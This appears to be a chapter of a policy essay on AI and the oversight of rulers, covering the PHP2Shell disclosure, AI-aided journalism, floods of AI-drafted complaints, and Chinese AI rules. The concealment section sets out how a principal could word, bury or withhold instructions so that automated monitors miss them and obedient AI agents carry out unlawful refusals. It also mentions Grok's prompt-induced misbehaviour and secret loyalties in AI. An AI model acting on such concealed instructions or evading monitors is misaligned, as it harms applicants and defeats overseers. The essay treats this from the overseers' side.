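About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. In one of them, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some of its internal data half-prepared and later treat it as valid.

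A developer had seen signs of this flaw two years earlier. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, although The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The developer was repairing one of Quarkslab's findings when he found the memory problem, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could show a working attack, and each possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing other developers to rewrite their extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation now calls a structural failure.

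On 30 July 2026 Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that pays for security work on open-source software. Twelve days later Calif's researcher reported a working attack based on the same flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the Google-owned security company Wiz sent its own findings on 24 August. The Foundation's security staff immediately made the repair their top priority, and it was ready ten weeks later.

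In this case, AI supplied proof as well as extra reviewers. PHP's developers already suspected the flaw but lacked proof strong enough to make them choose between unattractive repairs. AI could help political overseers in the same way. A committee that vaguely suspects a ministry of refusing applicants unlawfully can put off a decision for years, but that would be harder if AI found 40 refusals with the same unlawful wording.

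People who use AI to search for flaws still have to know where to look. Constantin reports in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that Calif used only models anyone could buy and considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, apparently without finding a working attack.

### The race to repair

Attackers can use the same models as defenders, and a repair can help attackers because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. PHP's developers therefore prepared their repair in secret for release on 22 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the secrecy broke down. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of an attack. On the morning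 of the release, the software supplier Chainguard put out repaired versions more than six hours early.

British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did, including Japanese banks. Amazon had already recorded an apparent attack on its decoy servers on 17 October, before the leak, and does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit it. But Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A later report, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, found that some attacks had succeeded. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that website owners had largely escaped mass hacking.

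The defenders did well, though nobody knows how much the early warning, the shutdowns or the difficulty of the attack contributed. The fix also protects only those who install it. PHP's developers no longer routinely update version 8.1 and older. They wrote emergency fixes for three old versions, but some website owners will never install them.

OpenAI says that its models now find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). If so, repair is now the bottleneck. PHP's security team is small, and a person still decides on every report. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Patch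 the Planet* describes paying engineers to check findings before they reach a project's developers, and then to help write the repairs. Funders of AI tools for journalists should likewise pay for verification and follow-up as well as the search.

### Half a million pages of expenses

Citizens do look at political records, but not for long. In June 2009 The Guardian put 458,832 pages of British MPs' expense claims online and asked readers to help examine them. More than 20,000 people took part, and they reviewed about 170,000 pages in the first 80 hours. Interest then faded, and they never finished.

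AI could have done the reading that volunteers got bored with and gave up on. At 500 words a page, the whole collection comes to about 230 million words. If a model cost $2 per million words, it could read everything for about $460. But if it flagged 2 per cent of the pages, and a reporter needed five minutes to check each one, the checking would take about 765 hours, or nearly five months of one person's working time. Most of that checking would need people with training.

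### ProPublica and the senator's list

An investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica in February 2025 shows how journalists can divide this work with a model.

1. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, published a list of more than 3,400 research grants from the National Science Foundation. He said they promoted "woke" ideology.
2. An editor, Ken Schwencke, downloaded the list and noticed grants that seemed out of place, including one for mirror coatings used to detect gravitational waves.
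3. The journalists gave the grant descriptions to a language model. They asked it to explain why the committee might have flagged each grant and to quote the passage that supported the explanation. If it was unclear why a grant was "woke", the model was to leave that answer blank.
4. Staff checked every detail they planned to publish.
5. They asked the people and agencies they named for comment. Cruz's office did not respond.
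6. The reporters Agnel Philip and Lisa Song published the story. One grant on the list paid for a study of how mint plants evolved. Its description used the word "diversify" about plants and mentioned a female scientist. Another paid for a device to treat severe bleeding, and its description contained the words "victims" and "trauma".

Asking the model for a quotation was probably the most useful part of the method, because a reporter can compare a quoted sentence with the original in seconds. Letting the model leave an answer blank made it less likely to invent one. However, the model's account of the committee's reasons could only be a guess. The journalists could prove only what the descriptions said, and that many had little to do with politics.

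Four of Raymond's premises held in this case. The list was public, people with the right skills examined it, and any reader could test the result against the grant descriptions. But only the senator who had published the list could correct it, and he did not want to. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants, including some on the list.

### Where rulers differ from software

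Open-source developers publish their code in full, while a government chooses much of what it publishes. Even published instructions may not be the ones an AI system follows. In May 2025 Elon Musk's xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In July Grok praised Hitler. People who read the published instructions found a recently added line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI removed the line. The company later blamed different instructions, which it said a faulty update had added. Publishing the instructions let outsiders find a suspect line quickly, but only the company could establish which text caused the behaviour.

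Software developers have a partial answer to this problem, called reproducible builds. Anyone can turn the published source code into a working program and check that it is identical to the one users download. An inspector could similarly compare the instructions a ministry publishes with those its agents receive. Volunteers could not make this comparison without access to the ministry's systems, so the public would have to rely on the inspector for it but could do the other checks itself.

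Findings about rulers are also harder to settle than findings about software bugs. PHP's developers can run a reported attack and see whether it works, but no test can show whether a minister who told her agents to "prioritise complete applications" wanted to save time or to exclude people who struggle with forms. Her supporters have a reason to choose the kinder reading, whereas almost nobody had a reason to insist that Heartbleed was harmless. Reporters can narrow the argument by leading with a fact anyone can verify, such as how many incomplete applications the agents refused without asking for the missing page.

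The biggest difference between open-source software and government is who repairs the fault. OpenSSL's developers were embarrassed by Heartbleed but wanted it fixed. In the xz case, a maintainer had created the fault himself, which is closer to the position of a ruler who gives an unlawful order. Linux distributors went back to an older version of xz without asking him, but citizens need a court, a legislature or an election to correct their government. Volunteers should therefore know in advance which of these they will take their findings to. Brazil's volunteer auditors found thousands of suspicious claims without having settled this.

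Journalists should also be careful about copying the way security researchers report flaws. Researchers usually warn a program's developers privately and give them time to fix the flaw, because early publicity helps attackers. A minister who gets the same kind of warning could use the time to delete records. But fairness requires reporters to let her respond before they publish, and her answer may show that they are wrong. They should therefore secure copies of the records before asking her for comment.

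## Handling false, careless and hostile scrutiny

Cheap AI tools let more people accuse those in power, and some of the accusations will be wrong. A tool can make a mistake, or a careless user can submit its output without reading it. A hostile user may want to harass someone or overload an office with work, and may not care whether the complaint is true. Better software reduces honest mistakes, but it also helps hostile users, because a well-written complaint takes longer to dismiss.

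### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. For years the project paid people who reported security flaws. By early July 2025 only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had proved genuine, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), and about 20 per cent were "AI slop". In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he dissects one such report. The faulty function it named did not exist, and the crash it described never happened.

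According to the Linux news site LWN, the project tried several ways to stop careless reporters. It asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone it banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The junk reports then largely disappeared, but the work increased. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. With twice as many reports and three times the share of genuine ones, curl had roughly six times as many real flaws to handle. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but better AI models probably explain much of the change, since developers of more than 20 other projects told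 Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

Even careful tools create a lot of work. In autumn 2026 curl's developers signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that on 5 November the service emailed them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. It rated 44 as low severity and supplied code to reproduce the problems. Stenberg finds that AI is good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether they threaten security, so a person has to assess each one, which takes hours or days. Even at three hours each, 45 reports would occupy one developer for more than three weeks.

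### Requests that public bodies must answer

The ICO says AI-drafted freedom of information requests sometimes misstate the law or cite rulings that do not exist. It advises authorities to politely correct the mistake, ask what the requester wants if that is unclear, and help narrow a request that would cost too much. It also offers them website wording to ask people to check AI drafts and remove anything they do not need. Checking a draft takes honest requesters a few minutes, but the wording won't influence anyone who sends requests without reading them.

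Ben Worthy surveyed local government information officers, who roughly estimated that people used AI to help with 5 per cent of information requests in January 2025 and 11 per cent a year later. He told MPs that these requests tend to need more work, although some officers found that AI had made requests clearer (House of Commons Procedure Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In the United States, the researcher David Cuillier concluded that AI had wholly or partly written at least 29 per cent of requests to the Education Department in July 2026. These figures don't measure how many requests were worthless.

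Companies send far more requests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that two firms each send about 180,000 requests a year to American public bodies, to find sales leads for businesses that sell to government. A third claims to send 10,000 a day, which would be more than twice as many as all federal agencies together receive. Town clerks still have to answer these requests, even though the firms are neither careless nor hostile.

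### Floods in American election offices

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, activists who believed it was fraudulent sent election offices large numbers of records requests. According to Green's *FOIA-Flooded Elections*, Maricopa County, Arizona, received 100 requests in 2019 and nearly 12 times as many in 2022. Some senders had copied a template and forgotten to fill in the name of the county. WFAE (2022) reported that Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer and Trump supporter, had told his followers to request the same voting records from every county in the country.

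The director of Colorado's association of county clerks compared the requests to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with traffic. KRDO reported that requesters often told clerks they did not know what the records were, only that they were supposed to ask for them. Green notes that many requesters acted in good faith. A campaign can therefore paralyse an office even if most participants are sincere, which makes a test based on each person's motive hard to apply.

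In a 2024 survey of local election officials, 62 per cent said that unduly burdensome requests significantly impeded their work (Kimball, *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials*). About the same share thought that such requests made up less than half of those they received. Officials may be too quick to call a request burdensome when someone wants to examine their own work.

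Other activists challenged voters' eligibility. A 2021 Georgia law specified that any voter can challenge an unlimited number of others in the same county. ProPublica obtained records of about 100,000 challenges from 30 counties and found that six people had filed 89,000 of them. About 11,100 challenges succeeded. Officials removed at least 2,350 voters from the rolls and gave at least 8,700 a "challenged" status, which can force them to cast a provisional ballot that officials review later.

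Activists challenged another 63,000 voters between July and October 2024, and counties removed or marked barely 1 per cent, according to the Associated Press's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia* (2024). Neither success rate measures how many challenges were correct. Counties set many aside because federal law restricts mass removals close to an election, and they upheld some they should have rejected.

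Some activists compiled their lists with software called EagleAI. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) explains that the software collects online obituaries because it has no access to the official death records that states can use. Challengers also rely on change-of-address lists, but people who redirect their mail have not necessarily moved.

### What a flood does to an office

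Suppose that an office can examine 200 complaints a month. It receives 100, of which 20 are sound, so it examines them all and finds all 20. AI tools then raise the number of complaints to 1,000, of which 40 are sound. If the office picks 200 at random, it will on average examine

200 × 40 / 1,000 = 8

sound complaints. The public has sent in twice as many sound complaints, but the office finds fewer than half as many as before. If a hostile group sends another 1,000 worthless complaints, the office will find only four.

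The office could filter complaints before examining them. The table shows what three filters would do to the original 1,000, with invented success rates.

| | Unsound complaints left | Sound complaints left | Sound complaints examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 960 | 40 | 8 |
| Evidence rule that stops 80% of unsound complaints and 10% of sound ones | 192 | 36 | about 32 |
| Fee that stops half of each | 480 | 20 | 8 |
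| AI triage that stops 85% of unsound complaints and 20% of sound ones | 144 | 32 | 32 |

The fee halves the number of submissions but doesn't help the office find more wrongdoing, because it deters honest people as much as everyone else. An office that judged the fee by the length of its queue would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

### Filters and their costs

Requiring evidence is usually the best place to start. In June 2024 the election board in Forsyth County, Georgia, rejected 742 voter eligibility challenges based on EagleAI's spreadsheets. It upheld 45 that included more detail, such as screenshots of government websites, as Niesse reported in *More voter eligibility challenges expected under new Georgia law* (2024). Because AI can invent evidence, an office should ask for something it can check quickly, such as the number of a contract and the page that contains the suspicious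 clause. This requirement most hurts insiders who heard an improper order but have no document to prove it. They need a separate channel in which an investigator can look for the document.

Limiting how much each person can submit works well when a few people cause most of the volume. A cap of 100 challenges each would have cut the six Georgia activists' total from 89,000 to 600. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October 2026. A cap on each person's requests to any one office would barely affect a reporter such as Steven Hsieh, who spread his requests over many local governments, but a national cap could stop him.

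Caps are easy to evade without identity checks, since one person can open many accounts. But an employee may be afraid to request records about her own minister if she must give the ministry her name. An independent body could verify her identity and pass on the request without naming her. Identity checks alone would not have prevented the Georgia challenges. The Brennan Center notes that a challenger there must be a registered voter from the same county or municipality, and the six activists met that condition.

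In Kimball's survey, 83 per cent of officials supported extra charges for unduly burdensome requests, and one said that most people back off quickly when they get a bill. Backing off does not show that a request was frivolous, because a small newspaper might back off too. The slum dwellers in Delhi whose information requests got them ration cards paid 25 cents each, and a $50 fee would have shut them out. A deposit that the office keeps only if someone fabricates evidence would be fairer, as long as people who cannot afford it can get a waiver.

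An office can also give priority to people whose earlier complaints proved sound. This favours experienced journalists over an insider with only one thing to report, so the office should reserve some capacity, perhaps 50 of the 200 monthly examinations, for newcomers. Hostile users can also earn a good reputation and then abuse it, as Jia Tan did in the xz project.

AI triage takes no time or money from honest users, but they may never learn that software rejected their complaint. In the table, triage leaves 176 complaints for an office that can examine 200. The office could use the spare capacity to examine a random sample of 24 complaints that the tool rejected. About 1 per cent of rejected complaints are sound, so the office would find about three sound ones a year this way. If it found 20, it would know that the tool was rejecting too many sound complaints.

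The triage tool should also be independent of the tool that produced the complaints. The Current's *New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (2024) reports that EagleAI's developer wanted county boards to use EagleAI to check challenges, including those that activists had compiled with it. A board that did so would probably repeat the software's mistakes.

Publishing complaints and their answers reduces duplicates. mySociety, a charity that runs a website where people make information requests in public, argues in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* that each published answer saves others from having to ask. Since 26 October 2026, curl has also handled all but the most serious security reports in public, so that outsiders can help to assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Over 90 per cent of recent submissions were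 not serious enough to need secrecy. Publishing works less well for accusations against named people, because an accusation can harm them before anyone has checked it.

### Who decides that a request is vexatious

Under the ICO's guidance, British authorities may consider refusing a request as vexatious when someone uses AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information, to disrupt the authority's work, or to join a campaign that sends many related requests. This would help an office facing a campaign like Lindell's. But the authority under scrutiny makes the initial decision, so it can call a request vexatious just because it is inconvenient.

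In March 2025 New Scientist reported on Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. Someone then asked his department, DSIT, for staff emails about the magazine's request for comment and for internal messages that shared the article. The request covered only two days. On 10 April DSIT refused it as a "grossly oppressive burden", the same reason it gave that day for withholding four other ministers' AI prompts.

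The two refusals use almost the same words, and neither states how many documents staff had found or how long they would take to review. In the reply about the ministers' prompts, DSIT suggested narrowing a part of the request about "an email with a specific subject line", which appeared only in the request about New Scientist. The department had apparently copied text from one reply to the other. This may have been haste rather than obstruction, but it casts doubt on whether anyone had weighed the burden of each request separately.

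Requesters can appeal a refusal. Tozers' *When 'Vexatious' Goes Too Far* describes a couple who asked an education trust in March 2024 for records of how it had investigated their complaint. The trust called the request vexatious, and the Information Commissioner agreed in February 2025. A tribunal later overturned that decision, but few people will pursue a request that long.

A government can also use the threat of overwhelming numbers of requests to justify restricting everyone. Australia's government proposed new fees and a ban on anonymous requests under its freedom of information law, and blamed "AI bots" and "foreign actors" for overwhelming the system. Rintoul reported in *Labor's blame of 'AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs' for FOI attack* that key agencies could not produce evidence of such cases. The government dropped the bill in March 2026 because it lacked Senate support,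 according to SBS.

A safer rule would require an authority that refuses a request to state how many documents it found, how many hours they would take to review, and what narrower request it would accept. An outside body could then settle disputes within weeks.

### People wrongly accused

The harm a false accusation does depends on who is accused. Joseph Riggs was homeless and had registered to vote at a post office box in Forsyth County. In 2022 an activist challenged his registration and those of 12 others with similar addresses. The county told Riggs to attend a hearing on a working day or send in paperwork. He was living in a tent, could not easily afford the journey or the lost wages, and did not remember seeing the option to reply in writing. The board removed him from the rolls, and he did not vote that year. Its vice-chair later told ProPublica that removing him had been a mistake.

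In neighbouring Fulton County, Chris Ramsey drove nearly two hours there and back to defend his registration while cancer treatment was suppressing his immune system. The challenge was over a clerical error in his address that he had already tried to correct. He kept his vote, but the challenger had put him through the trip merely by filing.

ProPublica found that some challenges identified errors in the voter rolls, though officials said routine maintenance would have corrected many of them. Officials in several counties knew of no challenge that had led to a successful prosecution for fraud. In June 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) objected that a proposed Georgia rule would make frivolous mass challenges easier.

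An office should check the evidence before it asks the accused to respond, let them reply in writing, and never remove a right because of a database match alone. If it has made an accusation public, it should publish any correction just as prominently.

Reporters can reasonably put difficult questions to a minister early because she has lawyers and a press office, which a caseworker usually doesn't have. If a ministry's logs show that AI agents unlawfully refused applicants, the account that started the agents may belong to a junior employee who was following orders. Investigators should find out who wrote the instruction before they name anyone.

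## Keeping pace with principals who use AI to conceal

Honest principals have to answer false accusations. Dishonest ones want to prevent true ones, and AI can help them too. Suppose that a minister has told her agents to refuse certain applicants unlawfully. She has four broad ways to stop overseers from finding out:

- Bury the instruction among so many pages that nobody reads the one that matters.
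- Word it so that automated readers pass over it.
- Withhold it from the records that the ministry releases.
- Never record it.

When a ministry obfuscates by burying evidence or wording it carefully, the evidence is still in the released files, so a better reader can find it. But no reader can find a page that the ministry has withheld or never wrote. So whether AI favours those who hide or those who look depends largely on which of these methods the principal can use.

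Most published evidence is about companies, which have filed the same kinds of report for decades. A manager who makes bad news sound better is usually acting within the law, so this evidence is only a rough guide to how a minister would hide a crime.

### Burying facts in volume

*Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) cites research showing that the median annual report of an American company more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013. New regulations and cautious lawyers also add pages, so a long report does not prove that anyone is hiding something. But the extra pages often add little information. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a study of over 30,000 American filings in which mentions of AI risks rose steeply, while descriptions of how companies were addressing those risks stayed generic.

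AI lets people pad documents with almost no effort. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that the amount of AI-modified text in corporate press releases rose sharply from early 2023, and suggests that generic wording may suit companies that have information to withhold. Sophisticated writing about a company's technology used to be some evidence of expertise because it was hard to produce, but *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has destroyed this signal. An overseer who receives a polished report on a ministry's AI safeguards should therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as decisions that staff reversed because of a safeguard.

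Language models can also remove padding, but Kim and colleagues withdrew a prominent study of this in October 2025, after a co-author's attempt to replicate key results did not support the findings. In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised managers' written commentaries and earnings calls, in which managers present their results and take questions from analysts. The summaries were less than a third as long as the originals. The researchers reported that the tone of the summaries explained share-price movements better than the tone of the originals, and that companies making losses padded more.

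Even a reliable summary would be a poor defence against burying, because it keeps a document's main points and someone who buries a fact makes sure it does not look like one. Overseers would do better to use a tool to check every page for something specific, such as whether the page contains an instruction for agents to refuse anyone, and to quote the passage behind each answer.

### Wording for automated readers

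Computers downloaded American companies' annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and toned down language that algorithms score as negative.

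A company might use fewer negative words because it has better news or because it is responding to investors' software. To separate these explanations, Cao and colleagues looked at how companies' wording changed when new reading tools appeared. In 2011 the economists Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investors' software could count them. BERT, a language model that takes account of context, became available in 2018. The timing of the changes in wording supports the view that companies were responding to the software.

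An overseer's tool could fail in the same way. If a committee publishes the list of phrases its software looks for, officials can stop using them without changing what they do. But if the committee keeps the test secret, outsiders cannot check it for errors or political bias. The committee could publish its general method and let an independent auditor inspect the details. It should also rely where possible on facts that wording cannot change, such as how many applicants the agents refused.

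### When silence is evidence

Withholding a record works less well if people treat silence as a bad sign. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the theory behind this. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report them, conceal them or be vague, but he cannot lie. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, she assumes that anything he withholds is very bad news, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

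Suppose an inspector scores five ministries on how lawfully they use AI, and each may publish its score or stay silent. The public knows the scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, but not which ministry got which. If all five stay silent, people assume each ministry has the average score, 60. The ministries with 80 and 100 therefore publish. The remaining three average 40, so the ministry with 60 publishes as well. The last two average 30, so the ministry with 40 also publishes. Only the worst ministry is still silent, and everyone can work out that it scored 20.

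This reasoning fails if disclosure itself harms a ministry. Suppose that publishing does as much harm as losing 25 points, perhaps because the inspector's report contains other embarrassing details. The ministries with scores of 80 and 100 still publish. But the one with 60 would be left with the equivalent of 35 if it published, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and the public assumes a score of 40 for all three.

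It also fails if people do not notice silence. Suppose that publishing is free, but half the public ignores silence and still assumes a score of 60. The ministry with 40 then does better by staying silent. The inattentive half gives it 60 and the sceptical half gives it 30 (the average of the two silent ministries), so its average score is 45.

In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, found that participants with private information disclosed only what was favourable. Many of the people receiving the information were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Voters rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a ministry withheld.

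If officials can plausibly say that no record exists, even a sceptical public cannot tell whether a silent ministry is innocent or guilty. A legal duty to keep logs makes that excuse much less believable.

### How AI can encourage silence

Giving the public more information can make principals disclose less. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) studies people who see a public signal related to what someone else privately knows. In the experiment, informed participants disclosed less when the signal was more favorable, because the others took silence to mean that the truth was close to the signal. People could end up knowing less than if there had been no signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, which made it accurate enough to influence people but too noisy to replace disclosure.

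A civic group's AI-generated rating of ministries could have this effect. If the tool gave a ministry 70 based on public information and the ministry knew its true score was 50, it would have a reason to withhold its records and let the rating stand. The group could reduce the problem by listing, next to each ministry's rating, the records that the ministry has failed to release.

AI tools' mistakes can also help companies conceal bad news. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper presented by the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu, models companies that choose whether to reveal what they know. Human readers sometimes miss a disclosure. AI readers in the model never do, but they sometimes wrongly report that a silent company has disclosed something. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent and may be mistaken for one that disclosed. These errors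 also make investors trust genuine disclosures less, so companies gain less by making them.

The researchers tested this with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They assumed that analysts with technical backgrounds were more likely to use AI, and compared companies that such analysts followed with companies that they did not. After the launch, managers in the first group issued fewer voluntary forecasts relative to the second, a drop equal to 19.8 per cent of the average rate. There was no such difference before the launch. Investors took in information faster, but the researchers found no significant increase in the amount of information in share prices.

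An analyst's degree is an indirect measure of AI use, and companies that attract technical analysts may have changed for other reasons. The effect may have weakened since the study. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about companies' forecasts 10,000 times, it often invented forecasts or missed real ones, and newer models should make these mistakes less often. But the study is still a good reason not to judge a tool by its reading speed, because principals may respond by giving it less to read.

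### Noticing what people leave out

AI can also make it easier to notice when people leave questions unanswered. *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts* (Liang and Carrasco Kind, 2025) used two language models to identify, classify and evaluate the questions that managers of large American companies failed to answer. These non-responses were associated with higher volatility and wider spreads, which suggests that the market was less certain about those companies.

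*EvasionBench* (2026) can be used to test such tools. It draws on 22.7 million questions and answers from earnings calls between 2002 and 2022, with 84,000 selected for training models and another 1,000, validated by people, for testing them. It acknowledges that evasiveness is subjective and a matter of degree. A manager may also have a good legal reason not to answer, so when a tool labels an answer evasive, that is a reason to ask again but not proof of wrongdoing.

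How someone answers can matter as well as what they say. *Lie to me* (2026) analysed 1,039 earnings calls and found that the audio contained information about evasiveness that the transcript did not. This information disappeared when the researchers swapped the audio between calls, so it came from the particular exchange and not from how managers generally sound. Legislatures should therefore keep recordings of hearings as well as transcripts. But judging honesty from a voice is risky, since a nervous witness may be telling the truth. It would be safer to use AI to list every question a minister did not answer, so that a committee member can repeat it before the hearing ends.

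### One page among a million

Suppose that a ministry holds a million pages and one of them incriminates the minister. The chance that overseers find it is

w × r × c × d

where w is the chance that someone wrote the page, r is the chance that the ministry releases it, c is the share of released pages that overseers read, and d is the chance that they recognise the page when they read it. The table assumes that a human team would always recognise it.

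| | w | r | c | d | Chance of finding the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reads 10,000 pages at random | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| AI reads everything and recognises 80% of such pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Same AI, but the ministry withholds half the pages | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Perfect AI, but the ministry withholds half the pages | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Nobody wrote anything down | 0 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0% |

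With AI, overseers are limited less by how much they can read than by whether records exist and whether the ministry releases them. When half the pages are missing, perfecting the AI raises the chance of detection from 40 to 50 per cent, while obtaining the missing pages raises it to 80 per cent.

The 40 per cent figure applies if the ministry withholds pages at random. A minister who knows which page incriminates her could release the other 999,999 and reduce the chance to zero. If she doesn't know, she can use AI to search for it before releasing the files. The number of pages a ministry releases is therefore a poor measure of its openness.

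False alarms also affect the team's chance of finding the page. If the AI wrongly flags one page in 1,000, the team has about 1,000 pages to check, well within the 10,000 it can read. If the AI wrongly flags one page in 20, the team has about 50,000 to check and can read only a fifth of them. The chance of finding the page then falls from 80 to 16 per cent, which is still far better than reading at random.

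But misconduct usually leaves more than one trace. An unlawful instruction might also appear in a progress report, an official's reply and the agents' own logs. If five pages each had an independent 40 per cent chance of discovery, overseers would find at least one of them 92 per cent of the time. The chances are not independent, since a minister who withholds one page will try to withhold the rest. To hide the instruction, though, she has to find every copy, including any outside the ministry.

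### The balance of advantages

The principal's greatest advantage is that she knows what she wants to hide, while overseers have to guess what to look for. She also decides how to give an order before anyone can ask about it. And if obedient AI agents do the hiding, she needs no human accomplices who might later talk.

The principal may also have better models than her overseers. Forethought warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few officials or company executives could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems, and that overseers may struggle to detect secret loyalties in an AI system if its developer is far ahead of them technically. It recommends sharing strong systems with several independent groups.

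A bigger computing budget helps her more with building tools than with reading. At the $2 per million words assumed earlier for MPs' expenses, a model could read a million pages for about $1,000, so a ministry gains little from being able to afford a hundred times that. But Forethought points out that better tools are hard to perfect when nobody can tell whether their answers are right. This is a particular problem for overseers, who seldom learn about the misconduct they missed.

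Overseers' main advantage is that they can fail many times and still find what a principal has concealed. As in searches for software flaws, many attempts help most when the searchers use different models and ask different questions.

Time also helps overseers, as long as the records survive. Managers who dodged a question in 2002 could not have prepared for the language models that now read their answers. A principal who words an instruction to get past today's software has to hope it will also get past every later model. Suppose five successive models have independent chances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of recognising such an instruction. The chance that all five miss it is 15 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

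Discovering concealed wrongdoing ten years later cannot undo a deportation or a coup, but it can still lead to a conviction. That prospect may deter a principal who expects to face the courts after leaving office. A principal who expects to stay in power for good has much less reason to worry.

AI probably helps overseers more than principals when the evidence is in files that overseers can search repeatedly, and helps principals more when they control which records exist and who receives them. Overseers who already have good reading tools would therefore gain more from compulsory logs kept by someone outside the principal's control than from slightly better models.

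### How to tell who is ahead

The studies of companies mostly measure one side at a time, such as how managers adapt to software or how well software detects evasion. A direct contest between the two sides would be more informative. An auditor could prepare realistic but invented files, have one team use AI to disguise known instructions in them, and have another team search for those instructions. If the auditor repeated the test each year with current models, a rising share of instructions found would suggest overseers were gaining. The test would measure only obfuscation, because the files would always contain the evidence.

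To study how records are withheld from overseers, investigators could use archives that open fully after a court case or a change of government. For each serious abuse, they could check whether overseers had received the crucial record but not read it, had read it without recognising its importance, or had never received it. If overseers had usually never received it, spending more on analysis would be a mistake. The archives would not include abuses that nobody wrote down, so investigators would also need witnesses.

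Researchers could also study companies that had to correct false accounts. They could run one model on the reports these companies filed before the truth came out, and on reports from honest companies. If the model flagged a smaller share of the dishonest companies in recent years than in earlier ones, with the same rate of false alarms, that would suggest companies had become better at hiding. If newer models then caught the dishonest companies that the first model missed, overseers would be catching up.

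The model's training data must not reveal which companies had lied. Forethought suggests testing forecasting methods on models trained only on text from before a certain date, which would work here too. The sample would still leave out the companies that were best at concealment, because nobody has caught them, so the test would make overseers look more successful than they are.

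## Keeping access to independent AI

Overseers can keep up with concealment only if they can use current AI models and rely on the answers. A government that wants to avoid scrutiny can interfere with both. It can block foreign AI services, license domestic ones, and require the licensed companies to restrict their models' answers. It can also monitor what people ask and punish them for what they do with the answers.

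### China's rules for public AI

China uses all of these methods. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) records that in July its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by Pan and Xu, sets out the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

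Article 14 requires a company that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. China has also required real names for internet services since at least 2012, so a clerk who asks a chatbot whether her minister broke the law has good reason to think the question could be traced to her.
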